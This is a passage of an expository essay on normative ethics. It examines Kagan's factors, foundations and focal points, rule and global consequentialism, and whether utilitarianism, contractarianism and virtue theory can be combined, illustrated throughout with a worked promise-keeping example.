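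Foundations can combine in other ways too. A hybrid merges parts of two devices into one. For example, a philosopher might reject any factor that would have bad results if everyone acted on it, a test that combines Kant's universalization with the consequentialist concern for results. A foundational pluralist uses separate devices to explain different factors. She might use a contract to explain the constraint against killing, and an ideal observer's concern for everyone to explain the importance of good results. Kagan compares this to a patchwork quilt, though he notes that a single deeper theory might explain why each patch belongs. Believing that several factors matter does not make someone a foundational pluralist, since rule consequentialists and contractarians typically believe this but use only one device.

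### Kantian arguments for consequentialism

Some philosophers have argued that a Kantian foundation supports consequentialism, though many readers take Kant to be its great opponent. R. M. Hare, who thought that Kant could have been a utilitarian, began with the meaning of moral judgements. As Smith explains, Hare held that someone who calls an act wrong issues a command that applies to every case with the same general features, whoever occupies each position. She must therefore be willing for people to follow it in all of those positions.

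Suppose someone condemns killing one person on the shore to save five who are drowning. Hare would ask her to imagine the case from the position of each of the six people. He expected that someone who did this vividly would come to care about all six sets of preferences and would prefer the act that best satisfied them overall. If all six want equally strongly to live, that act is killing the one. The argument derives utilitarianism from universal commands, without assuming that only results matter.

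Hare recognised that some people would go through the exercise and still reject utilitarianism. He called those who kept a different universal preference "fanatics", though it is not clear what justified this derogatory label. Later he argued that they were confused. He claimed that if I know how strongly I would want something in another person's position, I already want, just as strongly, to have it if I were in that position. Smith says that few philosophers were persuaded, and the claim looks false. I can know that I would crave cigarettes if I were addicted, and still not want anyone to give me cigarettes if that happened.

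David Cummiskey's *Kantian consequentialism* (1996) stays closer to Kant's own ideas and starts from the value of rational beings as ends in themselves. His later essay, *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011), replies to Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian. Korsgaard argues that basic moral principles have to be formal, meaning they test people's maxims without assuming any goal. Maximising satisfaction is a goal, so moral reasoning cannot begin with it. Cummiskey accepts this but asks whether moral reasoning could lead to such a goal. Kant himself thought that reason requires everyone to adopt certain ends, including the happiness of others. And a consequentialist can apparently will that everyone share her principle, since they would then promote the good even more effectively.

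In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (1989), Cummiskey had already argued that Kant's case for a formal moral law was directed against a sophisticated kind of egoism. Kant meant to show that moral motivation does not depend on the pleasure a person gets from satisfying her desires. A consequentialist can agree, since she may think that people should promote everyone's good whether or not they enjoy doing so. Kagan's *Kantianism for Consequentialists* (2002) also explores whether Kantian foundations are compatible with consequentialism.

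The obvious objection is that Kant forbade treating people merely as means, which killing one person to save five seems to do. A Kantian can also say that the duty not to kill is perfect, or strict, while the duty to help others is imperfect and applies only within the limits that perfect duties set. No number of lives saved could then justify the killing.

Cummiskey replies that this ranking of duties "needs to be shown and not just assumed". The five are ends in themselves as much as the one is, so the instruction to treat people as ends does not by itself establish that the duty to spare the one outranks the duty to save the five. He adds that even if there is a basic reason not to deceive or coerce people, it might not forbid a lie that prevents other lies. That depends on which reasons people can share, which he thinks is still an open question.

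This reply puts the burden of proof on the Kantian but does not prove that the killing is right. Rawls had suggested that utilitarians treat a person merely as a means when they deny him resources because someone else would benefit more. Harsanyi thought this stretched the phrase too far, and took its natural meaning to be using someone's body or abilities for other people's benefit "without proper concern" for his own interests. A consequentialist can say that proper concern means counting his interests equally with everyone else's, while a deontologist can say that it rules out killing him to benefit others. Kant's phrase is compatible with both readings, so each side needs a further argument about what respect for a person requires.

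### One foundation with two moral principles

Smith offers a derivation that supports neither side outright. He begins with the idea that people have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. An agent is someone who can learn about the world and act on her desires. Since Smith is asking what it is to be an agent, by "ideal" he means having and using these abilities to the greatest possible degree, not being morally good.

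Smith also requires that the ideal agent's abilities be robust, so that she would not lose them if circumstances were slightly different. But her earlier self might have neglected her abilities or sabotaged her plans, and other people might deceive her, obstruct her, or have failed to help her develop her abilities. Her position is fragile if she is safe only because she and everyone else happen not to want to do these things.

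Smith argues that the most straightforward remedy is for ideal agents to have two desires simply because they are ideal. They want everyone to have the abilities of an agent, and they want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Real people therefore have a moral reason to help and a moral reason not to interfere, whatever else they want. They also have a non-moral reason to do whatever they happen to want.

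The principle of helping resembles consequentialism because following it means promoting something valuable for everyone. The principle of not interfering resembles deontology because it concerns each person's own conduct, so it counts against killing someone even to prevent two other killings. The rower at the lake has a reason to save the drowning woman, a reason not to take the owner's boat, and perhaps a third reason, a strong desire to stay alive.

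Smith weighs these reasons by asking which option would come closest to the mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses that there would be in a world where everyone was ideal. He admits that this comparison is vague. Reflecting further on values such as freedom and equality might make it precise, but if it doesn't, people may need a social rule to settle what they should do. Smith suggests that some variations on the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, could be like this. If the same is true of the moderate deontologist's threshold, there may be no fact about whether it is 900 lives or 1,000 until a society adopts a rule.

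The derivation depends heavily on robustness. A critic could accept that ideal agents are good at learning and acting but deny that their abilities must be secure against changes in what everyone else wants. She could also argue that impregnable defenses would provide that security, since an agent who had them would have little to fear from other people, whatever they wanted. Smith can reply that agents still need others to help them acquire their abilities, but that seems to support the need for good parents more than the need to care about every agent. If only benevolent agents count as ideal, part of the moral conclusion is already in the definition of an ideal agent.

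### Whether the factors need a foundation

W. D. Ross found no single source for the duties on his list, and some philosophers think none is necessary. In *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka defends this approach, which he calls structural. A structural theorist explains a judgement by connecting it to a more general principle of the same kind. For example, people have stronger duties to their own children because they have stronger duties to anyone who stands in certain special relations to them. This explanation connects duties to children with duties to friends and raises the question of which relations matter, but it would not persuade someone who doubted that such relations matter at all.

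Hurka thinks that foundational theorists promise more but rarely deliver it. Sometimes their conclusions don't follow, and sometimes they follow only because the theorist has assumed them. His example is modern followers of Aristotle who define virtues as the traits people need to flourish, and flourishing as the exercise of rationality. If rationality is morally neutral, a person can exercise it in a cruel scheme as well as in a kind one. If it includes knowing that one should promote others' happiness, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

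He also objects that foundations can distort the duties they are meant to explain. We should make others happy because it is good for them. On the Aristotelian account, the ultimate reason is that doing so makes our own lives go better, which turns concern for others into concern for ourselves. One could object similarly to explaining Maria's duty by appeal to hypothetical bargainers. She should help her friend because she promised, and the bargainers seem irrelevant.

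Kagan's distinction between factors and foundations answers the complaint about Maria. A contractarian can agree that her promise makes helping right. He appeals to the bargainers only to explain why promises can make actions right, and Maria need not think about them on Saturday morning. The distinction helps the Aristotelian less if he really claims that a person's ultimate reason for helping others is their own flourishing.

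Kagan's demand for a satisfying explanation of the factors still stands. A follower of Ross can say that promises and gratitude both belong on the list, but can't give a common reason why. Hurka would answer that structural principles do provide an explanation, though a less grand one. Kagan also denies that explanation ends with the foundations. If a contractarian says that promises matter because bargainers would agree to keep them, one can ask why their agreement matters, and Kagan thinks that such questions eventually lead to metaethics. Since every explanation stops somewhere, demanding one is not enough to show that Ross stopped too soon.

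A device is worth adding if it can do something that a list of factors cannot, such as explain several of them at once or settle a weight that people's reactions to cases leave open. Harsanyi's contract arguably does this, since it supports both a concern for welfare and limits on what morality can demand. Hurka warns that the search for a unifying device tempts philosophers to simplify morality so that there is less to explain. He allows that failed foundations can be instructive, but he thinks that even philosophers who want a foundation should do the structural work first, because they cannot justify people's moral judgements until they know exactly what those judgements are.

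## Judging acts, rules, motives or character first

A contractarian who has described her bargainers still has to decide what to ask them. She could ask which rules they would agree to, or whether they would agree to the particular act Maria is about to do this Saturday. Kagan calls the thing she chooses to ask about, here rules or acts, the primary evaluative focal point. If she asks about rules, she then judges Maria's act by the rules the bargainers chose.

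Most of the details a theorist must fill in are specific to one device. A contractarian must say what the bargainers want, and a universalization theorist must say whether she is looking for contradictions or for bad results. But both must choose a focal point. Kagan thinks this is true of all or almost all the major devices, so he wants philosophers to study focal points in their own right. An argument for starting with rules might work for several devices or for only one.

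The table sets four devices against three focal points. Each entry completes the sentence "An act is right if ...".

| Device | Acts first | Rules first | Motives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | it has the best results | it conforms to the rules with the best results | someone whose motives had the best results would do it |
| Egoism | it is best for the agent | it conforms to the rules that are best for the agent | someone with the motives that are best for the agent would do it |
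| Contractarianism | the bargainers could agree to it | it conforms to the rules they would agree to | someone with the motives they would agree on would do it |
| Ideal observer | she would approve of it | it conforms to the rules she favours | someone with the motives she favours would do it |

Kagan mentions institutions, norms, intentions and character traits as further possible columns. He takes character traits to be the virtue theorist's choice, and he admits that he has no good way of organising the list.

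The choice of what to judge first can change which factors count. Unlike act consequentialists, for example, rule consequentialists give promises weight of their own. The choice also changes the form the factors take. A theorist who starts with rules ends up with principles to obey, one who starts with motives ends up with motives to have and act on, and one who starts with acts ends up with features that an act should have or lack. There may be several such features, since an ideal observer who looks at single acts might approve of one for its honesty as well as its results.

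A theory that judges motives first can judge acts in two ways. Suppose Maria helps her friend move only because she wants to borrow the friend's car. Someone with better motives would have helped too, so she acts rightly on Kagan's formula. In *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, Ord (2008) describes another version, on which an act is right when it comes from the best motives. Maria's act does not meet that standard. Ord cites Robert Adams as judging motives directly by the good they lead to, but finds it unclear how Adams would then judge acts.

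### Rule egoism and act contractarianism

Philosophers have studied some of these cells much more than others. Egoists almost always start with acts, and contractarians generally start with rules. Kagan points out that neither has to start there.

An act egoist will tell Maria to stay in bed on Saturday if that serves her interests best. Her promise matters only if breaking it would leave her worse off. Kagan thinks this is an unpromising foundation for ethics, because the agent's own well-being is the only factor it supports. A rule egoist asks instead which rules would serve Maria best if she conformed to them. People who keep their promises find it easier to get help when they move house, so a rule of keeping promises might well be among the best for her. Kagan thinks it at least possible that rule egoism would support many of the factors people already accept. It is less clear that the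 rules would protect anyone who could never help or harm her. A rule that required honesty only towards people she expected to meet again might serve her just as well.

An act contractarian asks whether the bargainers could agree to one particular act. The result can differ from that of the usual kind of contract even if the bargainers have the same motives and information. For example, Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone affected. If she considers only what Maria does this Saturday, she will want Maria to go to the food bank, because the average person does slightly better that way. If she has to choose a rule for everyone, she may reject one that allows such exceptions because she expects people to misuse it, and this would support the opposite verdict on Maria.

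### One promise under three theories

The same split appears among consequentialists. Suppose that general acceptance of a strict rule of keeping promises would produce 90 units of good. General acceptance of a flexible rule, which lets people break a promise whenever that would do more good, would produce 70. Suppose also that Maria would produce one more unit by going to the food bank this Saturday than by helping her friend.

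An act consequentialist says Maria should go to the food bank. The figures of 90 and 70 do not affect this verdict, because they measure what would happen if people in general accepted a rule, and Maria's choice on Saturday will not bring that about. A rule consequentialist says she should help her friend, because the strict rule is the better one and her promise falls under it. The extra unit makes no difference, because the rule consequentialist never compares the two acts by their results.

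A direct consequentialist takes a third position and judges the rule and the act separately by their results. He says that the strict rule is the better one for people to accept and that Maria acts rightly by breaking it. These claims are consistent because in the first he compares the strict rule with the flexible rule, and in the second he compares going to the food bank with helping her friend. He would contradict himself only if he also held, with the rule consequentialist, that an act is right because it conforms to the best rule.

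The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls a view "partial rule consequentialism" if it advises Maria to live by the strict rule but still judges her act by its own results. Full rule consequentialists use rules chosen for their results to settle which acts are wrong, how people should decide, and when blame is appropriate. Someone could also use such rules to settle how people should decide and when to blame them, but not which acts are wrong. That person might say that Maria did the right thing by going to the food bank but that her friend should still blame her, because blaming people who break promises has good results.

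### Whether the best rule is to do the most good

Critics of rule utilitarianism argue that it cannot really differ from act utilitarianism. If rules are judged by their results, then the best rule should be "always do what has the best results", because anyone who follows it always does the most good they can. This is act utilitarianism stated as a rule, and under it Maria should go to the food bank.

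Someone who starts from the strict rule can reach the same conclusion in stages. She first adds an exception for Maria's case, because keeping the promise there loses a unit, and then one for every other case in which breaking a promise would do more good. Each exception seems to improve the rule, which in the end forbids only what an act utilitarian would forbid.

Both versions of the argument depend on what it means for a rule to have results. Kagan wrote in 2000, in a passage that Ord quotes, that rules "don't generate results in and of themselves". They have results only when people obey, teach, accept, mock, ignore or otherwise respond to them. The critics have a strong case if a utilitarian judges rules by what would happen if everyone obeyed them perfectly, but if she judges them by what would happen if people generally accepted them, she also has to count what people do when they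 try to follow a rule and fail.

Suppose that perfect obedience to the flexible rule would produce 95 units. The strict rule is so easy to follow that it produces 90, whether people obey it perfectly or just accept it as real people do. If we judge the rules by perfect obedience, the flexible rule is better. But suppose that when real people accept the flexible rule, their mistakes reduce the total by 15 units and the loss of trust reduces it by another 10. The flexible rule then produces only 70, so the strict rule is better if we judge them by real people's acceptance.

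Maria also has reason not to decide by calculating because doing so can lead to mistakes and lost trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people often lack detailed information about the consequences of their acts, and that getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth.

The loss of trust is the most disputed of these disadvantages. Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in a society of calculators, while Singer and Lewis argued that it would not. The reply to the critics need not depend on who is right, because with the invented figures, restoring all the lost trust would raise the flexible rule only to 80, still less than 90. If people made far fewer mistakes, though, the flexible rule would have the higher figure, so whether rule utilitarianism collapses depends partly on how well people calculate.

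The reply also does not justify a rule with no exceptions. "Keep your promises unless someone's life is at stake" is easy to learn and hard to abuse, so general acceptance of it would probably do more good than general acceptance of an exceptionless rule. A rule utilitarian should keep adding exceptions until the next one would cause more harm through error and mistrust than it would prevent. The resulting rule would let Maria break her promise to save a life, but probably not to gain one unit at the food bank.

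Kagan asks whether the rule version of every other device collapses in the same way. Rule egoism looks vulnerable because he defines it by the rules that would benefit the agent most if she conformed to them, and perfect conformity to "always do what is best for yourself" seems hard to improve on. A rule egoist could avoid this by considering the effects of accepting a rule, including the agent's mistakes and other people's reactions to her. An ideal observer might favour rules of honesty or loyalty for reasons unconnected with results, in which case the utilitarian argument would not apply.

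### Judging everything directly

The direct consequentialist in the example gives no focal point priority. Kagan therefore distinguishes strict act theorists, who judge only acts directly and judge rules or motives by way of acts, from direct theorists, who judge all of them directly. He suspects that many people who call themselves act consequentialists mean the direct view, although most were unaware of the distinction and so had neither view definitely in mind.

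Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) gave the direct view its usual name, global consequentialism. On their definition, which Ord quotes, the right act is the one that produces the most value among the alternatives, and the same applies to motives and rules. Derek Parfit had already applied consequentialism to the climate and the colour of people's eyes, and Kagan extended it to atoms, sewer systems and suns. Ord finds the same approach in the classical utilitarians. Bentham thought motives were good or bad only because of their effects, and Sidgwick denied that universal benevolence was always the best motive, although he took universal happiness to be the ultimate standard.

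To judge something by its results, we have to say what role it is meant to play. Ord points out that the best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for her to instil in Rochester. Likewise, the best climate for Oxford might not be the best for Madagascar. With promises, the figures of 90 and 70 apply when people in general accept the rule. If Maria is unusually careful and everyone else follows the strict rule, the best rule for her alone to accept might be the flexible one. A direct consequentialist can accept both rankings because they compare the rules in different roles.

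In *Evaluative Focal Points*, Kagan argued that anyone who puts acts first and judges rules by the acts they lead to ends up abandoning act consequentialism in the strict sense. Suppose that rule A leads people to the right act in 99 decisions out of 100, but its one failure loses 500 units of good. Rule B leads them to the right act only 90 times, but each of its ten failures loses 2 units. If the act consequentialist counts right acts, she has to prefer A, although it loses 500 units and B loses only 20. To avoid this, she must weigh the acts by how much good they do. But then, Kagan argued, she is judging the rules by their results, and the fact that they produce right acts "does no real work whatsoever".

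Richard Chappell, who quotes this argument in *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009), thinks that Kagan overlooked results that do not come about through anyone's acts. He imagines a demon who threatens death and destruction unless people internalise a certain spelling rule, but does not care what they do afterwards. Internalising the rule would have excellent results, but someone who considered only the acts it led to would miss them. In a more ordinary case, Maria's friend might worry less because she knows that Maria lives by the strict rule, even in months when Maria has no promises to keep.

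The objection refutes the claim that the two views are the same, but it does little to make the indirect view attractive. Chappell himself called the indirect view "distinctly inferior". A consequentialist who cares about the friend's peace of mind when it results from Maria's act has no obvious reason to ignore it when it results from the rule she accepts.

### Whether global consequentialism adds anything

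Chappell soon became more sceptical about the distinction. In *Reasons Deflate Global Consequentialism* (2009), he argued that moral theory is fundamentally about reasons for action and reasons for desire. Maria can reason her way to helping her friend or to wanting to be more loyal, but not directly to being more loyal, so there are no separate reasons for character. When global consequentialists call a character trait right, they mean only that it is the most desirable one available. An act consequentialist can agree, because this is true by definition once everyone has settled which outcomes are best.

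A month later, in *Local Evaluation* (2009), Chappell withdrew even the concession that the indirect view is a distinct competitor. Someone who judges rules only by the acts they produce can say that the spelling rule is not good in that respect, and everyone can accept this. But to disagree with the global consequentialist, she has to say that the rule is undesirable all things considered, even though it would be better if people internalised it. Chappell thinks this is incoherent, because desiring something all things considered means desiring that it be the case.

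If he is right, act and global consequentialists have no substantive disagreement. Rule consequentialists still disagree with both, because they think that Maria should help her friend. The argument also doesn't obviously extend to Kagan's other devices. It works because consequentialists begin with a ranking of outcomes, which already settles which character is best. A contractarian has no such ranking, so if she says that the right motives are those the bargainers would agree on, she is making a claim that others can deny.

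Global consequentialists could reply that "right" means more than "most desirable" even when they apply it to character. Pettit and Smith use the word for motives and rules as well as acts, whereas Parfit and Kagan call motives and rules "best" and keep "right" for acts. Ord thinks the wider usage may make sense, since people say things like "You ought to be more considerate", which does not seem to refer to any specific act. But he also shows that "the right one" can differ from "what ought to happen". Suppose that killing Helen would do less harm than killing anyone else Maxwell could kill. Helen is then the best person for him to kill, and the right one on Pettit and Smith's definition, but he ought not to kill anybody. Ord's solution is that something ought to fill a role only if leaving the role empty would not be better.

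The wider use of "ought" has another problem, because the best character may exclude the best act. Gitlesen (2016) describes motives so strong that they make the best act causally impossible. Suppose the best motives for Maria include a loyalty so deep that she could not let her friend down for the sake of one unit. If she ought to have these motives and also ought to go to the food bank, she cannot do everything she ought. A theorist who calls the motives best but keeps "ought" for acts avoids making incompatible demands, and can say that someone with the best possible character will sometimes act wrongly. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends the global view against the charge of inconsistency, which she regards as the most common objection to it. She applies the test of consequences only to the kinds of thing it makes sense to call right or wrong, so she need not say that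 there is a right climate.

Parfit's theory also implies that Maria ought to try to acquire or keep the best motives. If she succeeds, she will act wrongly on Saturday because she earlier did what she ought to have done. Chappell adds that even if a trait would be good to have, acquiring it takes effort, and there may be something better to do with that effort, which makes such cases less common.

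Others doubt that consequentialists should have a theory of everything. McElwee (2020) argues in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that consequentialism is most plausible as a theory of how people ought to act, combined with non-consequentialist answers to other ethical questions. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, likewise defines the view by what it implies about actions. On his definition, consequentialists rank outcomes, which may be those of performing acts, complying with rules or inculcating motives, and the status of an action depends on that ranking. Consequentialists can still choose between the columns in the table, but whichever they choose, they use it to assess acts.

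### Counting motives among an act's consequences

A consequentialist who judges only choices may still be able to give motives a large role. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, applies the test of rightness to every choice a person faces, so his use of "direct" differs from Kagan's. He lists global consequentialism, which he had earlier defended with Smith, among the rivals of act consequentialism. He argues that both supporters and critics of the direct approach count what an act causes in the circumstances but overlook the goods and harms that depend on the attitude behind it.

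Pettit's example is helping a new colleague move into an apartment. The helper might be an opportunist who wants a favour, a good citizen doing what colleagues should, or a friend. The colleague gets the same help in each case. But an opportunist would stop helping once there was nothing to gain, while a friend would have helped even if it had been inconvenient or he had been in a bad mood. Pettit calls help of this kind robust and thinks the robustness is itself a good, because it lets people rely on one another. This good does not depend on what the colleague believes at the time. If she learns years later that he acted out of friendship, she learns that she had been receiving something valuable all along.

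This could change the verdict on Maria. The calculation that favoured the food bank by one unit included her friend's disappointment and the damage to trust, but not clearly the value of Maria's fidelity itself. If her fidelity is worth more than one unit, Pettit's consequentialist will tell her to keep her promise, as a rule consequentialist would. The two would still disagree if the food bank needed her badly enough to outweigh her fidelity but not badly enough to justify an exception in the best rule.

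Robustness is not obviously a consequence of an act. That Maria would have helped in the rain seems to be a fact about Maria, and she does not bring it about by helping on a dry Saturday. Pettit compares such acts to the work of an air conditioner. It keeps a room within a set range of temperatures and would have done so on a hotter day, so it brings about the steadiness of the temperature. He accepts that in the human case this effect comes from the act together with the intention or motive that controls it, not from the act alone. A critic could answer that he is then judging the act and the motive as a pair, which is a different focal point from the act alone.

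Pettit would say that the motive can be part of what Maria chooses. Some philosophers object that people can choose only what to do, not their motive for doing it. Pettit replies that Maria can choose to treat her friend's need as a reason to help, which is what a friend does. Over time, she can also become a better friend by breaking habits of neglect.

But Maria cannot give someone friendship if she first works out whether helping would do the most good overall. Pettit advises her to let friendship guide her and to start calculating only when a "red flag" goes up, for example when the friend wants help moving a body instead of furniture. He accepts that even generally good dispositions sometimes lead people to do wrong by consequentialist standards. If the food bank would still gain one more unit after she had counted everything Pettit wants to include, that would hardly be a red flag,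 and Maria would help her friend move.

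## Whether utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory can be held together

Kagan thinks a person could accept utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory without contradicting herself. A contractarian combines her theory with virtue theory if she asks which character traits bargainers would agree on before she asks about acts or rules. If she also thinks that only the goodness of results makes acts right, she accepts utilitarianism too.

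### Kagan's argument in steps

Kagan's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Utilitarianism is a claim about the factors.
2. Contractarianism is a claim about the device.
3. Virtue theory is a claim about the focal point.
4. Claims that answer different questions do not contradict one another.
5. So a person could accept all three theories.

Kagan never states the fourth premise explicitly, but he describes each claim as neutral about the other questions. For example, the contractarian claim that bargainers select the factors leaves open which factors they select, and the utilitarian claim that only results count leaves open why only results count.

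Neutral claims can still conflict when combined with other facts. If one witness says a car was a Ford and another says it dated from 1880, they are answering different questions and don't contradict each other. But they can't both be right, because the Ford Motor Company did not exist until 1903.

Theories can therefore be compatible in two senses. Their short statements may be consistent with each other, or the theories may remain consistent after someone has filled in what those statements leave out, such as what the bargainers want and how people with different characters behave. The fourth premise supports only the first kind of compatibility, which the two witnesses' accounts also have.

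Kagan concedes that "choices in one area may constrain one's choices in another area." He insists only that a philosopher can make up her mind about one area before she knows where she stands on the others. Someone who wants to believe utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory together also needs at least one full version of the combination that is consistent, and preferably one that she finds plausible.

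Kagan supplies part of such a version when he says that some kinds of contractarianism support utilitarianism about the factors. Harsanyi's contractarianism is an example, if its chooser judges acts one at a time. But a virtue theorist wants to judge character first, so the bargainers have to start with character instead of acts.

### Bargainers who choose a character

The bargainers could choose which traits people in their society will have, and an act would count as right if someone with those traits would do it. This procedure uses the contractarian's device and the virtue theorist's focal point. Whether it also yields utilitarianism depends on which traits the bargainers choose.

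The bargainers could choose between a society of pure maximizers and a society of promise-keepers. A pure maximizer cares only about total well-being and breaks a promise whenever she expects that to do slightly more good. A promise-keeper also cares about well-being, but she values keeping her word for its own sake and breaks it only when a great deal is at stake. Suppose the maximizers would average 60 units of welfare per person and the promise-keepers 75, because maximizers often miscalculate and find it hard to rely on one another. Bargainers who have an equal chance of being anyone, and who maximize their expected welfare, will choose the promise-keepers.

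A promise-keeper in Maria's position would keep her promise to help her friend move house, although the food bank could do slightly more good with her morning. Helping is therefore right, and the promise is part of what makes it right, because a promise-keeper gives weight to her word regardless of the effects of keeping it. Someone who set out to combine utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory now holds the last two with a deontological list of factors in place of utilitarianism.

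She might object that the bargainers considered only welfare. But rule consequentialists also start from good results alone and end up giving promises weight of their own.

With the same figures, a person can hold any two of the three theories together by giving up the third, so utilitarianism can be combined with either contractarianism or virtue theory, but not both.

| Theory given up | How the other two fit together | What Maria should do |
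|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The bargainers choose a character, and it is the promise-keeper's | Help her friend |
| Virtue theory | The bargainers judge Maria's act directly and prefer the higher average | Go to the food bank |
| Contractarianism | An ideal observer admires impartial benevolence above every other trait | Go to the food bank |

The ideal observer in the last row favours benevolence for what it is, not for what a society of benevolent people would achieve, so the gap between 60 and 75 does not affect her choice. With these bargainers and these figures, the three textbook theories do not fit together, even though each pair can be reconciled. Someone who compared them only two at a time might reasonably expect all three to fit.

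### What the figures would have to be

For all three theories to survive, the bargainers have to choose the pure maximizer's character. If they maximise expected welfare, a society of maximizers must average more than 75. Suppose that it would average 80 if its members never miscalculated and everyone trusted everyone else. Let *e* be the loss from their errors and *t* the loss from mistrust. The maximizers then come out ahead of the promise-keepers when

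80 − *e* − *t* > 75,

which means that the two losses together must be less than 5 units. In the original example they came to 20. If the maximizers halved their losses, they would average 70, and the bargainers would still choose the promise-keepers.

The three theories are consistent for some populations and not for others, depending on how well people calculate and how far they trust each other. This is because the bargainers are choosing traits for people to have, and a trait that works well in careful, trusting people may work badly in hasty, suspicious ones.

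The condition becomes harder to meet if the bargainers have more characters to choose from. They could consider people who keep promises unless a life is at stake, or who keep promises to friends more strictly than promises to strangers. They would have to prefer the maximizer to all of these characters. The bargainers might instead prefer a mixed society, in which a few maximizers run the food banks and everyone else keeps promises. They would then have chosen two characters, and the theorist would have to say which of them Maria should resemble.

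Even if the maximizers win, a real maximizer in Maria's position might overestimate how badly the food bank needs her and go there when helping her friend would do more good. If an act is right whenever someone with the chosen traits would do it, going to the food bank is right. But a utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results will say it is wrong. To make the two verdicts agree, the theorist has to ask what a maximizer would do if she made no mistakes.

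Virtue ethicists idealise their examples too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), by Rosalind Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove, says that a fully virtuous person has practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a mature adult succeed where a well-meaning child would fail. But even a fully virtuous person sometimes fails through ignorance that is not her fault, so the utilitarian needs a more perfect model than virtue ethicists do.

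A theory can consistently choose a character by how fallible people would fare with it and judge acts by what an infallible person would do. Similarly, a school can choose a teaching method because ordinary pupils learn well from it and still mark their work against a fully correct set of answers.

The result also depends on how the bargainers choose. Suppose that the maximizers cut their losses to 2 units and average 78, but do so partly by letting a few people fall to 5 units whenever others gain enough, while no promise-keeper falls below 40. Bargainers who maximize expected welfare will choose the maximizers. Bargainers who use maximin will choose the promise-keepers, and promises will again have weight of their own. Someone who wants to keep all three theories therefore has to defend a particular kind of bargainer as well as an optimistic view of maximizers.

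### What virtue ethicists claim

Many virtue ethicists would object that the combination is unfair to them because it treats virtue as something that bargainers hand out. Their objection depends on what makes virtue ethics a distinct theory. *Virtue Ethics, Kantian Ethics and Consequentialism* describes one common answer, that virtue ethicists start by asking what sort of character a virtuous person would have, whereas Kantians and consequentialists ask what makes an action right. If this were the only difference, Kagan would have no reason to withdraw anything, because people who ask different questions do not yet disagree. That essay itself remarks that this description leaves the opposition unclear.

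Hursthouse and Pettigrove accept that philosophers of every school can have a good deal to say about virtue. Consequentialists can define virtues as traits that yield good consequences, and deontologists can define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty. Virtue ethicists, however, resist defining virtue in terms of anything more fundamental. They treat the virtues as "foundational" and ground other normative notions in them. Hursthouse and Pettigrove cite Gary Watson's 1990 essay on the primacy of character, among other work, for the view that the central place of virtue sets the theory apart.

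Some virtue ethicists claim that virtue is fundamental in explanation as well as the first thing to judge. In the three-way combination, keeping promises is a virtue because the bargainers chose it. That makes their agreement more fundamental than the virtue, which these virtue ethicists deny. Hursthouse and Pettigrove would say that the contractarian has a "virtue theory", their name for any account of virtue, including one that belongs to another approach, but they would not call her a virtue ethicist. She does meet Kagan's requirement for virtue theory, which is only that she judge character first.

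Kawall (2009), in *In Defense of the Primacy of the Virtues*, defends a particularly demanding version of the explanatory claim. He thinks that rightness and goodness depend on virtuous people, and that philosophers should also explain the concepts of rightness and goodness in terms of virtue. One objection is that acts must come first, because people recognise virtue by looking at acts. Kawall answers that a doctor recognises a disease by its symptoms, although the disease explains the symptoms. He also compares virtue to love. Sending flowers may be evidence of love, but it counts as a loving act because people in love do such things. Likewise, Maria's neighbours may infer her loyalty from the boxes she carries, but carrying them is loyal only because a loyal person would do it.

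The comparison shows only that virtue could come first, as Kawall intends. His view also leaves a little room for a contractarian, because it allows something further, such as health or flourishing, to explain the virtues, provided that the explanation does not rely on rightness or goodness. She could try to describe her bargain purely in terms of what people want. But she would then have trouble keeping the utilitarian half of her view. Most utilitarians think that well-being makes results good whether or not virtuous people care about it, while Kawall wants to explain even the goodness of pleasure by the responses of virtuous people.

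Virtue ethicists differ in how much room they leave for a contract. Eudaimonists, such as the modern followers of Aristotle whom Hurka criticises, explain the virtues by flourishing, which in Kagan's terms is a device that competes with the contractarian's bargainers. Michael Slote goes further and uses motives to explain right acts, just laws and even the value of flourishing, without explaining the motives by anything else. If a contractarian accepted his view, her bargainers would have no role. But Kawall points out that Hursthouse rejects attempts to derive all moral concepts from virtue or any other single concept, so her position may be milder than the word "foundational" suggests.

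In his later book *Normative Ethics*, Kagan himself put the section on virtues in the chapter on teleological foundations, between the sections on egoism and act consequentialism. Teleological foundations appeal only to promoting some good, whether the agent's own or everyone's. This placement may not mean that he changed his mind, since the book introduces focal points in general alongside the foundations.

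Roger Crisp instead classifies virtue ethics by its factors. In *A third method of ethics?* (2015), he argues that virtue ethics, as an account of right and wrong action, is a form of deontology. He explains why in *Are we climbing the same mountain?* (2020). According to many virtue ethicists, an act is right if a virtuous person would do it. Crisp thinks this can't be what makes the act right, since a virtuous person does it because it is just, say, or generous, and not because virtuous people act that way. If these features make acts right whatever their effect on overall well-being, the view is deontological, and it contradicts utilitarianism about the factors.

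Kagan can answer part of Crisp's argument with the distinction that answered Hurka's complaint about the bargainers, between a person's reason for acting and the explanation of why that reason counts. Maria may help because she promised, even if promises count because a person of good character would care about them. So Crisp's argument does not stop a virtue theorist from judging character first.

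But Crisp is right about the factors that most virtue theorists will end up with. To avoid deontology, a virtue theorist needs a virtuous person who cares only about overall well-being. Hursthouse and Pettigrove describe an honest person who treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong, though perhaps not decisive, reason not to make it. A pure maximizer gives that fact no weight of its own. Virtue theorists who take their list of virtues from ordinary morality will therefore disagree with utilitarians about what makes acts right, even if they set out to claim only that character comes first.

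*The Collapse of Virtue Ethics* (2002) argues that Hursthouse's theory is inadequate in ways that suggest revising it into a kind of rule consequentialism. If she accepted the revision, she could still praise honesty and loyalty and give them weight when judging acts, but she would have to explain that weight by the good that honest and loyal people do.

### Two things called utilitarianism

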